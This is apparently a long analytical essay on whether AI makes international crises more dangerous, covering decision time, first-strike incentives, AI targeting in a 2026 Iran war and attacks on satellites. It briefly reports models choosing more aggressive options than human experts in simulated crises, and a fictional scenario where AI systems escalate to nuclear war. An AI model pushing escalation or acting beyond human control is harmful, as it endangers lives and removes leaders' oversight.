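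These studies are useful for finding faults before a government relies on a model, and for comparing ways to correct them. They provide much less evidence about whether AI would make a crisis more dangerous than it would be with human advisers alone. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. But in a real crisis a leader would hear from both models and experts, and none of these studies tested what leaders do with a model's advice.

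### Could machines restrain leaders?

Machines might also make leaders more careful. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes in war, and that algorithms might reduce these mistakes. Software can monitor radar all night without tiring. It can also show a president that the evidence is weak, which a junior officer might be afraid to say.

The Board's study of the Soviet war scare suggests how such a system could work. The Board criticized the American estimates of 1984 for giving a single firm conclusion. It argued that analysts should set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it is, and say what would happen if leaders wrongly dismissed it. In this case, the possible explanations were that the Soviets were spreading propaganda, fighting among themselves for power, or preparing for an attack they really expected.

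A small precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely, as with a doubtful alarm. Even if analysts had seen only a 10 percent chance that Soviet fear was real, toning down a military exercise would have made sense if it could prevent losses more than ten times as large as those it caused. Reporting only that the Soviets were probably bluffing would have hidden this. A language model can produce an assessment with several explanations in minutes, list the evidence against each and note which reports share a source. It can also answer the same question many times to show how much its answers vary.

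Some evidence suggests that people would use this information. The West Point cadets paid attention to how well tested their source was, although the public sample did not. But a stated probability helps only if it is roughly right, and nobody can check that for events as rare as surprise attacks. Leaders also choose how to set up the system. The instruction that made Elbaum and Panter's model less aggressive added fewer than 50 words, and an official who wanted support for an attack could write a different one just as easily.

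## Do leaders gain or lose time to decide in a crisis?

A leader who doubts a warning needs time to check it. Decision time is the hours leaders have between understanding a warning and having to act on it. AI can lengthen decision time by speeding up analysis, but leaders can easily lose the added hours if a rival uses AI to prepare an attack faster.

### The arithmetic of decision time

In a simple account, the time leaders have to decide is the time from the first visible preparations to the attack, minus the time analysts need to interpret the signs and brief leaders, minus the time the response needs. If the first signs appear 72 hours before an attack, analysis and briefing take 24 hours, and reserves need 36 hours to reach their positions, leaders have 72 − 24 − 36 = 12 hours to decide.

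| Who uses AI | Warning lead | Analysis and briefing | Response | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 72 hours | 24 hours | 36 hours | 12 hours |
| Defender only | 72 hours | 2 hours | 36 hours | 34 hours |
| Both sides | 40 hours | 2 hours | 36 hours | 2 hours |
| Attacker only | 40 hours | 24 hours | 36 hours | −20 hours |

If AI cuts the analysis to 2 hours, leaders have 34 hours to decide instead of 12. But if the attacker also cuts its visible preparation to 40 hours, leaders have only 2 hours, because the 32 hours of lost warning exceed the 22 hours saved on analysis. Even instant analysis would save only 24 hours in this example, which is less than the warning lost.

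The last row shows why a government might adopt AI even if it expected to end up with less time. Without AI, the defender would have to call up its reserves 20 hours before its analysts had finished, or call them up too late. Two states that fear each other could both reason this way and end up with less time than if neither had used AI.

AI probably would not cut the warning time for a ground invasion from 72 hours to 40, because trucks and trains still have to carry the fuel and ammunition even if AI plans their movement. Russia's build-up before February 2022 took months, and faster planning would not have hidden much of it. Air and missile attacks need less visible preparation, so their warning time is already short. AI could also lengthen warning time by picking up fainter signs earlier, although fainter signs produce more false alarms.

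Extra hours help even when an alarm is false, as most are. Leaders who can wait will see the feared date pass without an attack. If they have only 2 hours, they may respond to an attack that nobody had planned.

### How leaders could lose the hours they gain

Leaders can lose the time AI saves them even if their rival gets no faster. Once allies, generals and legislators know that a system can assess a crisis in two hours, they may expect a decision soon afterward and see any delay as weakness. A system that watches more places will also raise more alerts. If four more alerts arrive during the 34 hours and leaders spend 5 hours judging each one, they have 14 hours left, barely more than they had without AI.

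Military plans can use up the remaining time. If planners design a counterattack that works only if the order comes within 6 hours of the warning, leaders who want to keep that option have 6 hours, regardless of the figure in the table. Or planners may see the extra time and propose a larger mobilization that takes 60 hours, which leaves 72 − 2 − 60 = 10 hours. A government can avoid these losses if it notices them, but it has much less control over how quickly its rival prepares.

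### Why many scholars expect leaders to lose time

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a journal's special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller expect AI to influence that decision in two ways, through automated defenses that act without a human order and through systems that advise leaders. Automated defenses can respond faster than people can intervene. Governments also interpret a rival's behavior by assuming it comes from people who feel fear, hold back and send signals meant to calm a crisis. A machine might not send or recognize such signals. One contributor, the law professor Ashley Deeks, imagines a war that starts partly because an autonomous underwater vehicle does not recognize a warning shot.

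Advice from machines could slow leaders down even if people make every decision. The United States has 18 intelligence organizations, many of them rivals, and Erskine and Miller think each is likely to use AI in its own way. A president could then receive several conflicting machine assessments, or a vague compromise between them. Sorting this out would take hours, though the disagreement could also be useful if it stopped the president from acting on a single mistaken assessment.

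Little of this rests on observation. Erskine and Miller call their expectation "speculative." They infer it from the spread of AI in other fields, governments' wish to keep up with rivals, and AI companies' military partnerships. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, know of no AI system that advises leaders on whether to go to war, except indirectly through intelligence, so they analyze a hypothetical one. They cite a 2020 RAND wargame in which AI-enabled systems were poor at interpreting human deterrence signals, which made escalation more likely. But that game predates today's language models, and one game cannot show how often this would happen.

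Assaad and Williams also point out that a fast answer may rest on evidence of different ages, because sensor readings, intercepted messages and news reports reach a system with different delays. A recommendation that appears within seconds may combine a launcher's position from an hour ago with a diplomat's message from yesterday. Leaders might then have to use some of the time saved to find out how old the evidence is.

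The contributors do not all agree. The philosopher Karina Vold argues that AI could help commanders by narrowing their options and compensating for fatigue. Zatsepina accepts that AI could in theory make deterrence more stable, but thinks this would require transparent algorithms, shared rules and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. That objection applies more to joint arrangements than to faster analysis. In the example above, the defender gains 22 hours from its own software even if the two sides completely distrust each other.

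Dennis Phua makes a narrower argument in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Software can detect and classify unusual activity in seconds, but leaders still have to work out what it means, consult allies and judge how their response will look. They also need less certainty to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion. A fast warning may therefore lead them to put forces on alert before they understand what the rival is doing, and they would then have to interpret the rival's reaction as well.

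If Phua is right, cutting the analysis to 2 hours is too optimistic. If interpretation took 10 of the original 24 hours and AI saved only the other 14, the defender would have 26 hours to decide instead of 34. Against an attacker that prepares in 40 hours, it would have to respond 6 hours before it understood the warning.

Phua's main example is a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, which other governments could have read in several ways, though Phua says it was not an AI crisis. Phua also cites the false Soviet missile warning of 1983 and a 1995 case in which Russian leaders had to judge whether a Norwegian rocket was a threat, but does not treat either as evidence that AI will cause similar crises. These two cases are better evidence that time to reassess a warning is valuable. Phua's argument is plausible mainly because states already react to each other's precautions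 without AI.

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) examines conventional conflicts that turn nuclear although neither side meant them to. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side crosses a threshold that it considers harmless but the other considers important. Johnson argues that AI could strengthen all three causes that the political scientist Barry Posen identified in 1991: the security dilemma, the confusion of war, and military doctrines that favor attack. More precise conventional weapons could make a limited strike look like the start of an attack on a rival's nuclear forces. Large amounts of unverified information could push leaders toward mental shortcuts. Chinese analysts already worry that American AI could overwhelm their air defenses and leave commanders less time to respond.

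This is a theoretical argument. Johnson describes the effect of new disinformation techniques on a nuclear crisis as "empirically untested." He also says AI could reduce the danger by cutting the number of false alarms and by helping China tell whether an incoming attack was nuclear or conventional.

A later policy note, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025), illustrates the danger with stories labelled as fictional. In one, set in 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. AI systems on both sides treat each response as a new provocation, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. Such a story can alert planners to a route to war that they had overlooked, but it cannot show that the route is likely, because the writer decides how the AI systems behave. This one also depends on Taiwan letting software deploy missile batteries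 automatically, and on officials on both sides failing to regain control.

### Days to decide in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis gives better evidence that time improves decisions. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missile sites on 16 October 1962. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012), he met his advisers daily and decided four days later to blockade the island. In a December 1962 television interview, published by The American Presidency Project, he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours.

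Kennedy was judging his own decision after it had succeeded, but secret recordings support him. On the first day he leaned toward bombing the missile sites. Over the next few days his advisers pointed out that an air strike might miss some missiles and would kill Soviet soldiers. They did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons, so an early attack followed by an invasion could have been even more dangerous than they feared.

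When Kennedy showed members of Congress the evidence, several of them suggested a different course. He thought they would have agreed with him if they had also spent five days going through the alternatives. But General Curtis LeMay, by then head of the Air Force, had several days to consider a blockade and still thought it would look weak.

Faster analysis would have given Kennedy little extra time to decide in the Cuban missile crisis. A U-2 photographed the sites on 14 October, and analysts identified the missiles the next day. Kennedy had time because many of the missiles were not yet ready to fire and because Khrushchev did not know that the Americans had found them.

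While leaders in Washington discussed the crisis for days, the officers on one Soviet submarine had to decide within minutes whether to fire a nuclear torpedo. American depth charges were exploding nearby, and the officers did not know whether a war had started. Assaad and Williams recall one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, who reportedly opposed firing. Software that briefs a president faster would not have helped these officers.

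### Four days in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 left much less time between moves. India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), which draws on 30 interviews, describes intense exchanges of missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls it the two countries' most significant crisis in several decades, with attacks that reached farther than before. Dawn's *The 12 hours that changed everything*, a Pakistani account, reports that on the final day India attacked military bases in Pakistan, Pakistan struck back, and the two sides had a ceasefire by the afternoon.

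There appears to be no evidence that AI set this pace. Aircraft, missiles and drones let two neighbors attack each other within hours, whether or not AI helps direct them. India took two weeks to launch its first strikes, so the crisis sped up only once the fighting began.

AI did reportedly play a part in disinformation. The Irregular Warfare Center describes synthetic audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which spread online alongside fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. It says the fakes spread faster than intelligence services could check them and could easily have prolonged the conflict. We can only guess how close they came to doing so. But fakes like these can leave leaders less time to decide, since analysts have to rule them out before briefing anyone. Disinformation still makes it hard to establish what happened during the four days, which is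 another reason to be cautious about what drove the pace.

### Ways to give leaders more time

A hotline lets a government ask its rival directly what a military movement means. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following year. India and Pakistan settled their 2025 ceasefire over a hotline between their directors of military operations, but according to The Independent, the two officers did not speak directly until the last day of the fighting.

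Sehgal, Saifi and colleagues, in *How India and Pakistan agreed to an uneasy truce*, report that Pakistani officials said the deal had been in the works for several days. American and other diplomats had also been pressing for one. The hotline therefore helped complete an agreement both sides wanted, but it had not stopped the fighting from escalating. A government planning an attack can also lie over a hotline. A call is more useful if one side offers something the other can check, such as sending a unit back to its barracks.

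Rivals could also agree to pause for a fixed time before responding to a warning, but such a promise is hard to verify, as Schelling saw. The location of forces is easier to check. If both armies kept their ammunition and bridging equipment a day's travel farther from the border, the warning lead in the example would rise from 40 hours to 64. Leaders would then have 26 hours to decide instead of 2.

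A government can slow its own decisions without any agreement. Johnson's policy note recommends several human confirmations before any major military action. These would catch few mistakes if everyone relied on the same information, and leaders with only 2 hours might skip them. Phua suggests asking whether a response is visible to others, is reversible, creates commitments that are hard to undo, or closes off later options. By this test, a government could start collecting more intelligence immediately but wait before moving troops or making public promises. Phua does not recommend delay in every case, since waiting can also be dangerous.

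*AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine 2025) collects policy proposals from the same research project as the special issue. In one, Neil Renic argues that governments should keep some "slack" in their procedures so that people can adapt when something unexpected happens. He also proposes virtual-reality exercises that vary how fast events unfold and measure the effect on decisions. Such exercises could supply some of the evidence this debate lacks, although participants would know the crisis was not real.

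Forces that can safely wait are the most reliable remedy, because they do not depend on a rival's promises or on leaders following a procedure under pressure. If aircraft are in strong shelters and most troops are already near their positions, a defender might need only 6 hours to respond. Even with both sides using AI, its leaders would then have 40 − 2 − 6 = 32 hours to decide. Similarly, Horowitz tentatively expects that the more confident a state is that its nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. He is tentative because military use of AI is still at an early stage.

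Not every country can safely wait. Shelters and spare airfields are expensive, and a small state could lose its capital before its reserves arrive. AI might make waiting safer or more dangerous. Benjamin Zala, another contributor to the project, thinks software for detecting anomalies could make a state more confident that its nuclear forces would survive. Erskine and Miller point out that constant surveillance with rapid analysis can make mobile forces easier to find, and a government that believes its forces are no longer hidden has more reason to act on an early, doubtful warning.

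## Does an intelligence advantage tempt a state to strike first?

A state that can find its rival's commanders, aircraft and launchers has a better chance of winning if it attacks before they move. First-mover advantage is the gain in the chance of winning from attacking first. If it is large enough, two states that would both prefer a peaceful deal to war cannot trust each other to keep one. AI can increase this advantage by finding targets faster, but it can also help a state survive a surprise attack or help a government see that its own attack would fail.

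### When no peaceful deal survives

Fearon illustrates the temptation to strike first with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff, so neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone.

Suppose state A wins a war with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.5 if state B does, and each side's losses from fighting equal 0.08 of the value of what they are disputing. A can expect 0.7 − 0.08 = 0.62 from attacking first, so it will keep a deal only if its share is at least 0.62. B can expect 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42 from attacking first, so it will keep a deal only if A's share is at most 0.58. No share meets both conditions. If A took 0.6 and B took 0.4, both would do better than in a war they started at the same moment, but each could gain another 0.02 by attacking first.

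In general, A's chance of winning is *p*<sub>f</sub> if it strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if B does, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A needs at least *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> from a deal, and B will allow it at most *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. No deal satisfies both if *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, that is, if the gain from striking first exceeds the combined costs of war. If war costs each side 0.12 instead of 0.08, the combined costs of 0.24 exceed the gain of 0.2, and deals that give A between 0.58 and 0.62 satisfy both.

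One-sided intelligence can raise the gain from striking first back above the costs. Suppose A learns where B's commanders and air defenses are, which raises A's chance of winning with a first strike from 0.7 to 0.78. If A's sensors also give it earlier warning of an attack by B, its chance of winning when B strikes first might rise from 0.5 to 0.58.

| Situation | A's chance if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Least A will accept | Most B will allow | Deals that survive |
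|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War costs each side 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.58 | none |
| War costs each side 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| Same costs, and A can find more targets | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.62 | none |
| Same costs, and A also gets better warning | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.70 |

Peace is possible in the last row, where A's intelligence is best, but not in the row above. AI damages crisis stability most when it helps a state find targets more than it helps the state survive an attack.

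Fearon doubts that first-mover advantage often causes a war by removing every deal. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had been at peace while they had the same weapons, and attacking first also had political drawbacks. He thinks the advantage usually narrows the bargaining range, which makes other causes of war worse. In this example, with costs of 0.12 and no first-mover advantage, the range would run from 0.48 to 0.72. The advantage in the second row removes five-sixths of that range, which leaves much less room for error if the two sides are hiding what they would accept.

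There is only weak historical evidence for the broader argument that war is more likely when attackers have the advantage. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), Fearon compared this argument with the record of European wars over that period and called the support "decidedly mixed." The argument fits the fact that the major powers have avoided war with each other since nuclear weapons appeared. It also fits the fact that neighbors have fought far more often than states without a common border, though neighbors also have more to quarrel about.

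### Advantages that expire

A first-mover advantage is more tempting if it will soon disappear. Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, calls sharp changes in relative power "windows" of opportunity and vulnerability, and describes three ways they lead to war. A declining state may attack while it still can, make mistakes by rushing its diplomacy, or stop negotiating because it expects a rising rival to break any agreement later. Van Evera attributes nine major wars since 1756 at least partly to real or imagined windows.

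Knowing where a target is may give a state an advantage for only a few hours. In the third row of the table, A gets 0.78 − 0.12 = 0.66 by attacking today. Once B's commanders move, A is back in the second row, where the best deal it can get is 0.62. So A attacks today, even though the two sides could have reached a deal tomorrow that both would keep.

Israel's wars with Iran show how quickly knowledge of a target's location goes out of date. In June 2025 Israel redirected a missile in flight because its target, an Iranian general, had walked from an office to a nearby apartment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). In March 2026 Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected a clerical assembly to choose a new supreme leader, but the members had met online. An Israeli official said the aim was only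 to stop the meeting.

Information about buildings stays accurate for longer, but it also goes out of date. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a preliminary US military assessment of a missile strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had changed. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played any part.

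Other intelligence leads, such as access to a rival's phone network or better software for reading images, last for months or years. A government may still fear losing one to a security update or a defector. Suppose a lead gives state A a 0.7 chance of winning a war against state B now and a 0.5 chance once the lead is gone, and each side loses 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting. A can expect 0.6 from fighting now. Once the lead is gone, B can limit A to 0.4 of whatever value remains, because A could expect no more than that from war. If a tenth of the value comes before then, and A gets all of it, waiting gives A at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. This is less than 0.6, so A has a reason to start a preventive war. Powell traces preventive war and war from first-strike advantage to the same source, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

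If state A expects its intelligence lead over state B to grow, A can get better terms by waiting, and B is the one with a reason to attack. Governments could easily misjudge which position they are in, because the leading AI models change every few months and nobody outside an intelligence service can see how well the service uses them.

Van Evera thinks such misjudgments cause more wars than real windows do. In his lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, he writes that first-mover advantages are very rare but that states often believe in large ones. He also thinks the spiral Schelling studied, in which each side fears a surprise attack by the other, almost never happens. Perhaps this is because states seldom see themselves as a threat and so do not expect others to fear them. If he is right, better intelligence should prevent some wars by showing states that the windows they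 believe in do not exist. It could also cause wars if live video of a rival's capital makes a small opportunity look decisive.

### Why a secret advantage is hard to bargain with

A state with an advantage could use it to get a better deal instead of going to war. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* explains why this is difficult when the advantage depends on secrecy. A rival has no reason to concede anything over a capability it doesn't know about, but revealing the capability may help the rival find a way to counter it.

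In the last row of the table, both sides would keep a deal that gave A 0.68. But if B does not know how good A's software is, B will think the second row applies and may offer only 0.6. A can demand more, but B expects A to exaggerate. A could prove how good its software is by telling B where B's commanders met last night, but they would then meet somewhere else. A therefore gets more from its advantage by fighting than by negotiating, even though a peaceful deal exists.

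A state is sometimes better off revealing a capability than keeping it secret. Green and Long find that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated, or if they doubt that the rival can counter it. In 1961 the United States could announce that it knew how few missiles the Soviets had, because Moscow could not stop the satellites from flying overhead. According to CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a state in a crisis might reveal a secret weapon as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

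A state that reveals it has hacked a rival's camera network risks losing access, since the rival can unplug the cameras. Better software for analyzing satellite images is easier to reveal, because the rival can know about it without learning how to hide. But a demonstration convincing enough to change the rival's offer might also show the rival which movements the software missed.

### The opening strike on Iran

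On the morning of 28 February 2026, Israeli missiles struck a leadership compound in Tehran and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. An Israeli military official quoted in Arab News' *CIA tracked Iranian leaders for months ahead of attacks* (2026) said three strikes in three places within a minute killed Khamenei and about 40 other senior figures. The United States and Israel had timed the start of their war to catch these leaders together.

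Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026) reconstructs the preceding week. On Monday 23 February, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told President Trump that Khamenei and his advisers would meet in Tehran on Saturday. The CIA made an initial check and had fully confirmed the information by Thursday. The same day, Trump's envoys reported from Geneva that talks with Iran were going nowhere. Trump avoided dwelling on Iran in his State of the Union address so that Khamenei would not go into hiding. He gave the final order on Friday afternoon.

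The intelligence clearly changed the hour of the attack. The United States and Israel had planned to strike at night, but they switched to the morning when they learned that Iranian leaders would be together then, according to *The CIA helped pinpoint a gathering of Iranian leaders. Then Israel struck* (Barnes, Bergman and colleagues). *Israel, US launched strikes as Iranian leader met with inner circle* (Landay, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) also reports the change.

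The evidence that it changed the date is more mixed. A US official told Axios that the original plan was to attack in late March or early April. But Axios also reports that the two governments had considered attacking a week before 28 February and put it off, partly because of bad weather. So they were already prepared to attack ahead of the original plan when Netanyahu told Trump about the meeting. The meeting may explain why they chose that Saturday, but not the whole change from spring to February.

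It is harder to say whether the intelligence affected the decision to go to war at all. Trump had already approved the idea of an attack but had not decided when or under what circumstances the United States would join in, according to Ynet's *The decisive conversation between Trump and Netanyahu before strike on Iran*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, while facing criticism for having suggested that Israel had drawn the United States into the war, said that the operation "had to happen anyway" and was only a question of timing. But three people briefed on a later call between Trump and Netanyahu believed that Netanyahu's arguments and the fleeting chance to kill Khamenei contributed to Trump's final order.

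By late February many officials thought an attack very likely, so the intelligence probably did not change the president's mind about going to war. But a delay of a few weeks could have mattered, because another round of talks was due the following week and Oman, the mediator, said Iran was willing to make concessions. Acting on the chance to kill Khamenei cut short whatever opportunity remained for a deal, which resembles the rushed diplomacy Van Evera describes.

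The attack fits the definition of preventive war better than that of preemption. Trump said he believed Iran was going to attack first, but Rubio told congressional leaders on 24 February that Israel was likely to attack and that Iran would then retaliate against American targets. The White House's stated aims included destroying Iran's missile production and making sure Iran never got a nuclear weapon. Those are reasons for preventive war, and the intelligence provided an opportunity to begin it.

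The opportunity was also less rare than it seemed. Israeli intelligence had been tracking meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the previous year, and one official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the group met almost every week. They would probably have met again, though perhaps somewhere safer. Officials feared that once a war began, the leaders would retreat to bunkers beyond the reach of Israel's bombs, according to The News International's *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026). That gave officials a strong reason to target the leaders first in any war, but a weaker reason to start the war that weekend.

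### What AI contributed

Israeli officials say a new, classified AI platform searches the data Israel collects from Iran for clues to leaders' movements. The data include video from hacked traffic cameras in Tehran. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) reports that algorithms helped Israel work out where people near the leadership compound lived, how they got to work and who protected them. In *Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence*, an Israeli source told Shalev and Diamond that the system is an AI-powered "target production machine". It takes in images, intercepted messages and reports from spies, and produces precise coordinates, which a team of people then checks.

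None of these accounts establishes that AI discovered the meeting on 28 February or its change of time. They also disagree about which country learned of the meeting. Axios credits Israeli military intelligence, while Barnes and colleagues credit the CIA. Two people told the Financial Times, whose report The News International carried, that the Americans also had a human source, which was firmer evidence than the hacked cameras and phones. Almost all the officials spoke anonymously, and they had reasons to advertise Israel's technology and to protect its spies.

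American use of AI is better documented in the campaign against Iran than in the decision to begin it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces, confirmed that they used AI tools to sort data, but he did not name the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Klare writes that Maven, which by then included Anthropic's Claude, helped choose targets and weapons. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Claude was also used for intelligence assessments and battle simulations before the strikes. Nobody has published what those assessments concluded or shown that they reached Trump.

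AI probably helped Israel turn years of surveillance into a usable picture of Iranian leaders' movements, and so increased the advantage of striking first. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer, said AI let Israel use data it already had but could not process. No public evidence shows that AI recommended the war. More than half a dozen current and former Israeli intelligence officials told the Financial Times that killing Khamenei was a political decision, not simply a technological achievement.

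### A crisis game with a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* tested how experienced officials might react to a rival's AI in a crisis. In early 2023, the researchers ran two crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. The other group knew that Purple had AI, but not how much it had or how it used it.

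Purple's moves followed a script that became more violent in each of three rounds. Purple first pressured Green's ally, then launched a limited missile strike, then made widespread conventional attacks on both countries. Players chose responses from a menu and rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how they first responded, which parts of Purple's forces they wanted to attack, or how much nuclear risk they saw. CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities did not change the perceived risk of escalation. The groups differed significantly only in the last round, when players who did not know about Purple's AI chose harsher conventional attacks. They argued that a strong attack would make up for what they did not know and persuade Purple to stop.

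This is only weak evidence that an AI advantage is harmless. With about 15 people in each group, the game would reliably have detected only a very large difference. The harsher response could also be due to chance, since CSIS made at least six comparisons, and six independent comparisons have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive. The game also varied how much players knew about Purple's AI, not which side had better AI. Because Purple always attacked first, no player had to decide whether to use an intelligence lead to start a war.

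The players' discussions are still useful. Those who knew about Purple's AI tended to send low-level signals, expecting its systems to notice them. Those who did not know about it were more likely to probe with medium-level moves to find out what Purple could do. If real governments behave this way, keeping an AI capability secret could provoke a rival as well as fail to deter it. CSIS argues that AI is likely to support deterrence to the extent that it reduces uncertainty, but concludes that AI is as likely to destabilize as to stabilize.

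### When an advantage preserves peace

A clear advantage can deter the weaker side. In the table, A's better warning lowers what B can get by attacking, from 0.38 to 0.30. If B knows this, it is less likely to start a war and will accept worse terms to avoid one, as Early and Gartzke expected with satellites.

Good intelligence can also lead a government to decide against an attack. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning with a first strike, then discovers that B has hidden many of its launchers and that the true chance is 0.58. If A's costs of war are 0.12, it will now accept a settlement worth 0.46 instead of insisting on 0.58. In 1962, President Kennedy's advisers warned him that an air strike might miss some of the missiles in Cuba. Van Evera argues that governments often exaggerate their chances of winning, and that many wars would not happen if the losers could foresee the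 outcome.

Being able to strike first decisively does not necessarily make war more attractive. Fearon points out that some military technologies increase the chance of both total victory and total defeat. A government that cares most about survival may then become more cautious, because it has more to lose if the war goes wrong.

Iran was attacked despite these reasons to expect peace. Its leaders had good reason to know about Israel's advantage, since Israel had killed many of their commanders in June 2025. In September a senior Iranian lawmaker said publicly that Israel controlled the cameras at Tehran's intersections. But Iran's leaders did not offer terms that Trump would accept or protect themselves. Khamenei had two bunkers but was above ground when the missiles hit. Moving the leaders underground, or holding their meetings in separate places, would have removed much of the advantage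 of striking that morning.

Israel's intelligence was also much better at finding Iran's leaders than at showing what would follow their deaths. The CIA had expected a hardliner to succeed Khamenei, and he was succeeded by his son, whom many consider more anti-American. After a month of bombing, senior Israeli officials described the government in Tehran as battered but stable. By late August, Trump was relying on sanctions and a blockade, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026). In Fearon's condition, the advantage of striking first is a better chance of winning the war. A government is likely to overestimate that chance if it judges it by how many targets it can find and hit on the first day.

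## Would a crisis begin with attacks on satellites and sensors?

The more a state relies on its sensors, the more a rival gains by disabling them. Maven and similar systems need a steady supply of images and signals, much of it from space. An essay in The Space Review describes AI targeting as a processing layer on top of a network of satellites. A government might start a war with a counterspace attack, which means jamming, blinding, hacking or destroying satellites or their ground stations. A government might also mistake a lesser disturbance to its own systems for the start of a war.

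### Why blinding helps most before the fighting

Satellites can warn a defender only before it knows that an attack is coming. In the earlier example, leaders saw the first signs of an attack 72 hours ahead. If the attacker disables the satellites that would have shown those signs, leaders may learn nothing until the first missiles land. Once the war has started and the defender has moved its aircraft and called up its reserves, disabling the same satellites cannot restore the surprise, but it can still keep the attacker's forces from being found.

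Disabling a defender's satellites also warns it that an attack may be coming. An attacker that does this three days early gives the defender three days' notice, so the attacker has reason to wait until the last hour. A defender that suddenly loses its satellites may therefore conclude that it has only an hour before the attack.

Suppose a crisis has already raised the chance that a rival is preparing to attack this week to 1 in 20. Suppose also that half of all rivals planning an attack would first disable the defender's satellites, and that in a week when no attack is planned, the satellites have a 2 percent chance of failing for some other reason. If the satellites fail, the chance of attack rises to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.019), or 57 percent. With the payoffs Schelling used, that is high enough to make striking first the better choice. The defender has also lost its best means of checking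 whether an attack is coming. With working sensors, a quiet week would have lowered the chance of attack from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 370.

If rivals jam each other in 20 percent of crisis weeks without going on to attack, the same silence raises the chance of attack to only 12 percent. Routine jamming is therefore less alarming, but it also makes a real attacker's jamming easier to mistake for routine.

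### From jamming to destruction

The table lists the main methods, starting with those that do the least lasting damage.

| Method | Can the victim recover? | Who can see it? | How a government might misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming (drowning a signal in noise) or spoofing (imitating it) | Yes, when it stops | Anyone using the signal nearby | Protection against drones looks like cover for an attack |
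| Dazzling a satellite's camera with a laser | Usually, though a strong laser can do permanent damage | Mainly the satellite's owner | A natural light source looks like a laser, or hiding an exercise looks like hiding an invasion |
| Hacking | Usually, within hours or weeks | Often nobody at first | Spying looks like preparation for sabotage |
| Bombing a ground station | Only by rebuilding it or using another | Everyone | An attack on one user looks like an attack on all the countries the station serves |
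| Destroying a satellite in orbit | No, and the debris threatens other satellites | Every country that tracks objects in space | A limited blow looks like the start of a general war |

Attacks on satellites are often hardest to interpret when their effects are easy to reverse. In late 1975, intense infrared light from the Soviet Union repeatedly overwhelmed sensors on American missile-warning satellites. Some people suspected a Soviet laser, but American officials concluded that the light came from burning gas pipelines. Destroying a satellite would more clearly be an attack, but its purpose might still be unclear. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, pointed out in 2018 that the United States uses the same satellites to warn of nuclear attack and to help defend against conventional missiles. A rival that attacked them to get its conventional missiles through could appear to be preparing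 a nuclear strike.

Satellites can also threaten each other without doing any damage. In CSIS's panel discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Clayton Swope says the most worrying sign in low orbit is a satellite that matches the plane of another's orbit. This takes a lot of fuel, and an ordinary communications or imaging satellite has no reason to do it. The satellite could be inspecting the other, experimenting, or getting into position to attack.

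### The promise not to interfere

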